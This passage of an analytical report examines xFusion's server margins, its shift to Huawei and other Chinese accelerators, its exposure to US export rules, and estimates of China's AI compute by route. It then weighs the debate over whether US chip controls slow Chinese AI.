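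Cheaper accelerators are another possibility. A server with the same number of chips costs less if the buyer switches from Nvidia's best available chip to a less expensive Chinese one. Other parts probably did not get cheaper, since the average price of xFusion's general-purpose servers rose from 79,000 to about 130,000 yuan over the same period.

Some of xFusion's large customers supply core parts for their own orders, and these may have included the accelerators. If a customer supplies 340,000 yuan of chips for a 770,000-yuan server and xFusion never takes them onto its books, xFusion records a sale of 430,000 yuan, but its profit for building the machine may hardly change. The estimates fit this fairly well, with gross profit per server of about 50,000 yuan in 2025 and between 38,000 and 48,000 yuan in early 2026. At the old 6.55% margin, xFusion would have earned only 28,000 yuan on a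 430,000-yuan server.

But a shortage would also fit the price fall. xFusion's margin on general-purpose servers rose from 9.29% to 21.85%, which customer-supplied accelerators can't explain. The explanations may overlap, because a server that leaves the factory without accelerators could well count as a "basic configuration". The price fall can't show how fast xFusion is moving to Chinese chips unless the company publishes the number and type of accelerators it installs.

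### Why the 2025 margin fell

xFusion's AI server sales rose by 7.1 billion yuan in 2025, but its gross profit on them fell by 0.74 billion yuan. The company blames the decline in its margins on large internet customers, which buy in bulk and bargain hard. These customers' share of revenue rose from 26% in 2023 to 50% in 2024 and 58% in 2025.

The change in customer mix can't explain the whole fall in margin, however. Internet companies' share rose by about 8 percentage points in 2025, while the AI server margin fell by 5.4 points. For the mix alone to explain this, the margin on other customers would have to be nearly 70 points higher than on internet companies, which is not believable. The mix may have changed more for AI servers than for the company as a whole, but even a 30-point shift would require an 18-point gap. xFusion must also have accepted lower margins from similar customers,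 paid more for parts without passing on the full increase, or sold a different kind of machine.

Competition probably accounts for some of this. Inspur's main-business margin was below 5% in 2025, according to 高, so xFusion was not unusually bad at bargaining. Parts bought from customers could also matter. If xFusion buys accelerators from a customer and records their full price in the finished server, they add a lot to revenue and little to profit. The effect is reversed when the customer keeps ownership of the chips, so the margin depends as much on the accounting treatment as on the arrangement itself.

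The first half of 2026 is the strongest evidence against blaming internet customers alone for the earlier fall in xFusion's margin. Their share rose again, to 67%, yet the company's overall margin recovered to 15.49%. 中金在线 attributes the recovery to strong demand, tight supply and cost control. Internet companies, which bargain hard when servers are plentiful, have less choice in a shortage.

### What pushed buyers towards Chinese chips

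US rules started the shift by taking Nvidia's best chips off the market and making the permitted ones hard to plan around, but they can't explain all of it. The July 2026 order book dates from almost four months before Nvidia decided to stop shipping the H200 to China, and customers were ordering mostly servers with Chinese chips while licensed Nvidia chips were still arriving.

Beijing had meanwhile made those chips risky to buy, even with a US licence. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects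 less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones or cancel the purchases.

State procurement gives Chinese chips a more direct advantage. Guidelines from late 2023 steer government bodies towards approved Chinese processors, and since January 2026 domestic products have had a 20% price preference in government purchasing. But xFusion's state customers buy too little to explain its orders for domestic-chip servers. Internet companies accounted for 67% of first-half revenue. If they had the same share of July orders, and every other customer bought only domestic-chip servers, those other customers would account for 33 points of the 73% domestic share, and internet companies would still have placed more than half of the domestic orders. The Nvidia restrictions and the pressure on private buyers therefore probably matter more to xFusion than the procurement rules.

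The evidence for price as a cause is weaker. Customers who wait a year for a chip are probably not choosing it for its low price. Liu Miao, founder of a Guangzhou computing company, told 央视财经, in remarks republished by 第一财经, that demand might be more than ten times supply and that buyers had turned very firmly to Chinese systems this year. Liu sells computing capacity and has an interest in describing it as scarce, but the account fits xFusion's improved margins.

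Adopting a cheap chip can also be expensive. *上海龙头企业闪耀国芯展，全产业链协同订单“爆棚”* (张, 2026) lists questions that buyers of large Chinese systems must answer, including whether they need to rewrite their models, whether the building needs more power, more cooling or stronger floors, and whether each million tokens of output will cost less.

This shift also makes xFusion's stockpile harder to value. Inventories rose 68% in the first half of 2026, and the company had set aside 0.83 billion yuan against a fall in their value, according to 东方财富网's *超聚变9月21日将发布桌面AI超算* (2026). That is 2.3% of the total, below the 3–5% that 中金在线's June article on the listing calls prudent for chips whose prices change quickly. Nvidia chips in the warehouse would protect xFusion against another US restriction but would be worth much less if Beijing stopped customers from buying them, while Ascend chips have the opposite risks.

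### Dependence on Huawei

xFusion doesn't need a US export licence to build servers with Ascend chips, but it does need Huawei to allocate it the chips. Huawei designs the accelerators, the links between them and the software that customers' models run on, so xFusion depends on it about as much as it would on Nvidia. Huawei also sells complete systems, and when Ascend chips are short it can put them in its own machines instead of supplying xFusion. Li (2026) reported in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* that Huawei would publicly show one such system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for the first time in July 2026.

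xFusion has other Chinese suppliers to turn to. At a Shanghai trade fair in October, MetaX showed a cabinet with 64 accelerators and Iluvatar CoreX one with 144, as 张 reports. These companies are also designing whole cabinets, however, and Enflame developed its system with ZTE, one of xFusion's competitors. A customer who has already moved its software from Nvidia to Ascend would have to adapt it again. Racks that accept several chips make xFusion a more flexible buyer, but they don't do that work.

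xFusion is still subject to US export rules when it uses Huawei's Ascend chips. On 13 May 2025 BIS warned that companies using advanced Chinese accelerators risk breaking those rules, and named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The warning rests on General Prohibition 10, which forbids buying, selling, using or servicing an item while knowing that someone has violated the export rules in connection with it. BIS reasons that Chinese chips above the 3A090 thresholds were probably designed with American software or made with equipment that depends on American technology. If a chip was produced that way without a licence, the violation occurred before xFusion received it.

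BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US rules, then removed the phrase. The guidance itself warns only that using the chips may violate the rules. It tells companies to confirm with the supplier that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the delivery of the finished chip. Huawei probably can't show this for a chip it developed in response to US sanctions. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who carries out or helps with the American measures may be breaking Chinese law.

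This leaves xFusion in an awkward position, because it has promised to follow both US and Chinese export-control law. If it refused Ascend chips because of the US guidance, it would lose much of its AI business and could face penalties in China. Continuing to sell them gives the US government a possible reason to put xFusion on the Entity List. BIS has little practical power to stop Huawei from delivering chips to Zhengzhou, but it can stop legal deliveries from Intel and AMD.

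xFusion still depends heavily on those deliveries. In the first half of 2026, general-purpose servers brought in 44% of its revenue but about 62% of its gross profit. Some of these servers use Arm or Chinese x86 processors, but the business Huawei sold in 2021 was built on Intel processors. Even if xFusion replaced nearly every Nvidia accelerator it sells, most of its gross profit could therefore still be exposed to a US decision to stop the deliveries, and its Ascend sales could be one reason for that decision.

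## What xFusion's case shows about China's access to AI compute

xFusion's sales reflect only some of the ways China gets AI compute. A Chinese AI company can do without xFusion, or any other Chinese server maker, by renting Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre or buying a smuggled server that an American company built. Other companies import American chips under licence, keep using American chips they bought before a rule took effect, or buy Chinese accelerators.

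Analysts usually add up the compute from each route in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiply by the number of chips. This leaves out memory and software, so it undervalues chips with fast memory, such as the H20.

### China's compute by route

ChinaTalk's spring 2026 estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, covers most of the routes by which China gets AI compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggled chips in more detail.

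| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before a rule took effect | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk: Nvidia and AMD sales, mostly A100 to H20 |
| Licensed imports in 2026 | 80,000–96,000 in one quarter | none published | Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales, at an assumed $25,000–30,000 per H200 |
| Chinese accelerators | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk: units sold by each designer |
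| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk: simulation from known data centres |
| Diverted chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI: simulation from alleged cases, through 2025 |

ChinaTalk's own total is 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about 14% of the 20 million that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the workloads of Chinese AI companies, was nearly the same, but it involved even more guesswork, so the match may be partly luck.

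The total has grown since then, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects it to reach 4.6 million by the end of 2026 (정, 2026, *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). IFP attributes about 24% to foreign data centres and 22% to smuggling, which leaves about 2.5 million for legal imports and Chinese chips together.

Rented compute is the least certain part of China's access to AI compute. ChinaTalk estimated a range of sizes for each known foreign data centre, then scaled up the total to account for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers of any nationality could rent about 9 million H100-equivalents of the chips sold by the end of 2025, which sets a very high upper limit on what China could be renting. IFP expected Chinese companies to rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but its forecast predates the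 November rule on remote access. Nvidia has since told partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report that 정 cites.

To estimate the number of diverted chips, Epoch AI started with court cases and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It allowed for false allegations and assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of what smugglers divert. It combined this with a second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, so a mistake about either would change the estimate a lot.

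Some restricted chips reach Chinese institutions directly. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities. *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (Radio Free Asia, 2026) describes a June 2026 tender in which the centre, which is on the Entity List, bought RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. The purchase is evidence of weak enforcement, but it was worth only about $22,000 and added almost nothing to China's compute. The graphics cards may also have been the version Nvidia makes for China.

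A server maker such as xFusion can build machines around legally imported chips and Chinese chips. Together, these chips account for about 48% of ChinaTalk's total, and xFusion shares the business of building servers around them with Inspur, Huawei and others. Rented chips are already in foreign data centres, and the largest diversion case involved finished Supermicro servers. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases does not include xFusion.

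### What limits China's own chips

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to a separate report by Epoch AI. The 2026 chips will have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower IFP estimate, which puts Huawei's output at 1–2% of American production.

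Part of the gap comes from manufacturing, because US and allied controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, out of China. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with the 224 million that TSMC fits on Nvidia's newest chips.

SMIC also has to discard more of the chips it makes. In a simple model of chip production, the share of working dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. Assuming 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 45% of 400 mm² dies. Huawei reduced the die size by almost exactly this much between the Ascend 910C and the new 950, probably to get more working chips from SMIC.

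The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked next to the processor that supply data much faster than ordinary memory. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that China had acquired 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, including 7 million from Samsung in the month before US controls took full effect in December 2024. It predicted that this stock would run out and that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026.

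Patel and colleagues correctly predicted a shortage of Chinese HBM but underestimated how many Ascends Huawei would make. They thought the supply would allow 250,000–300,000, close to Epoch AI's estimate that only 240,000 of this year's Ascends use Chinese HBM. But Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of its 2026 production, to use slower, more plentiful memory. Most of the rest use leftover or smuggled foreign HBM.

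CXMT, China's main memory maker, is expanding HBM production quickly, but it also has good reasons to make other kinds of memory. It earned 33 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 during a worldwide memory shortage and has started taking orders for ordinary server memory from Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Can China’s memory chip giant CXMT keep thriving after IPO* (Liu, 2026).

Chinese accelerators can also contain foreign-made parts. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and a teardown of the 910C found Korean memory. A server that xFusion counts as domestic may therefore contain a processor made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

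Software limits what customers get from Huawei's finished Ascend chips. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia.

### Making up for weaker chips with more of them

The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's current chip with faster memory, does about a thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022, though the two have similar memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 has twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth and nearly seven times its speed at 4-bit operations.

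Huawei does better with whole systems, such as its CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of the older 910C chips. The table compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The speeds and power figures come from SiliconANGLE's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 server as an alternative to Nvidia’s AI infrastructure* (2025), and the memory bandwidth is calculated from the individual chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
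|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Speed (thousand trillion operations/s) | 300 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | 1,230 | 576 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | about 145 |

Each Ascend chip in this comparison is about a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, but Huawei uses more than five times as many. Software splits a model across them, and if the links between the chips are fast enough, the customer gets something like a single large machine.

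Huawei's system uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. It also needs many more cables, switches and optical parts, all of which can fail. These problems grow with size. The new Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins up to 8,192 chips, but Huawei can't give every pair a full-speed connection. Chips in the same rack exchange data quickly, while traffic between distant racks shares links, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work close together.

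China can obtain electricity for AI data centres more easily than chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts for AI computing, but *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Joining Huawei's Ascend chips into larger systems makes better use of the supply without increasing it.

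### Do the controls reduce China's compute?

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls slow China's AI by reducing its compute, and that the delay is worth more than the lost sales and the push towards self-reliance. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made this case in December 2025, after the Trump administration approved H200 sales. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he writes that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028.

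Smugglers and foreign data centres already provide nearly half of China's compute, which is as much a reason to enforce the controls better as to drop them. Smuggled chips also cost more and come without Nvidia's support.

A harder objection is that Beijing restricts Nvidia chips too. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Beijing told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. If Chinese companies can't buy the chips anyway, removing US controls would add little compute. McGuire dismissed Beijing's refusal of the H20 as almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but a year later Beijing is still discouraging purchases, so it looks more like a lasting policy. Licensed sales reached $2.4 billion in a quarter, but a full year at that rate would supply only 10–13% of McGuire's three million chips.

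Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington stops smuggling, restricts foreign rentals and ends H200 licences, the American advantage doubles from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly. Under a looser policy that lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the 2030 figures are 5 times and 3 times, respectively. The controls therefore make much more difference if Chinese chip production grows slowly.

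### Does less compute slow Chinese AI?

*Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026) cites IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. IFP says the gap is small largely because of distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. If distillation is that effective, an advantage in chips may give the United States only a short lead.

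National totals may also be the wrong measure. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China only needs to concentrate enough chips for one lab to match its American rivals, and that it already had enough for the largest training runs, which then used about 100,000 GPUs. But McGuire estimates that the compute for a leading training run grows 4.2-fold a year, so a cluster that matches the frontier one year has about a quarter of the compute needed the next. The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 suggests that Huawei, at least, isn't keeping up.

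RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run, so a country short of compute can still produce an excellent model but have less left for experiments and for serving users. The latest evidence supports this. 정 reports that Zhipu is having trouble developing its GLM-5.5 model as foreign compute becomes harder to get, and that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access altogether. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

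A lack of money could explain some of the shortage, though. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion this year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get the chips. Both explanations are probably true, since start-ups are short of capital even when chips are available.

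### Is the delay worth the cost?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies think the controls are self-defeating because Chinese developers who can't get American chips will learn to use Chinese ones, and the United States will lose sales and the influence that comes from supplying the hardware. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended H20 sales in 2025, arguing that they would stop Huawei from dominating its home market and spending the proceeds on better chips.

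The market has moved as Huang warned. Nvidia had 66% of China's AI GPU market in 2024, and Bernstein analysts expect its share to fall to about 8% in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI describes a feedback loop that could reinforce this shift: more work on Ascend exposes faults in Huawei's software, and fixing them makes the chips easier to use, which attracts more work. xFusion's engineers already contribute to this process by adapting customers' models to Chinese chips. If Nvidia returned, those customers would have little reason to pay to adapt their models back to its chips.

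McGuire responds that Huawei could already sell far more Ascends than it can produce, and that extra revenue wouldn't get SMIC the lithography machines it needs. CXMT's profits also suggest that a lack of money isn't holding back Chinese HBM. China's wish for self-reliance predates the controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing set out its plan for a leading semiconductor industry in 2014. Nvidia can hardly meet American demand, so McGuire expects sales to China to come partly at the expense of other customers.

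Nvidia's argument is strongest on software, because software habits persist after a chip shortage ends. It is weaker on dependence, because Beijing would have to let Chinese companies become dependent on US chips again, and its recent policy has moved away from that.

The value of a few months' delay depends partly on how AI develops. Rhodium Group identifies recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as the central point of disagreement. If the first country to achieve it gains a decisive lead, even a short delay could justify large losses. Huang expects AI to keep developing gradually. If he is right, lost customers and a stronger Huawei matter more.

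### What xFusion's growth can prove

xFusion's growth is good evidence that the controls have not stopped China from building AI servers, and that Chinese customers will buy domestic accelerators in large numbers. It is poor evidence of how much compute they get.

At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, a customer who could choose either chip would get about 70% less 4-bit computing speed for the same budget by buying Huawei's. The customer would lose much less on work that mostly involves fetching data from memory, because memory bandwidth per dollar would be about equal. xFusion could record the same revenue whichever chip the customer chose.

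The number of AI servers xFusion sells is a poor guide to the number of accelerators they contain. xFusion sold about 46,000 AI servers in the first half of 2026. If each had contained eight Ascends, they would have used about half of Huawei's Ascend output for those months, which is hard to believe because Huawei also supplies its own systems and other partners. Eight Ascends at $20,000 each would also cost about 1.1 million yuan, more than twice the average price of those servers.

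xFusion's sales also don't measure how much AI compute the controls have kept from China. With unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips, xFusion might have sold fewer servers with far more compute in each, or more servers and more compute.
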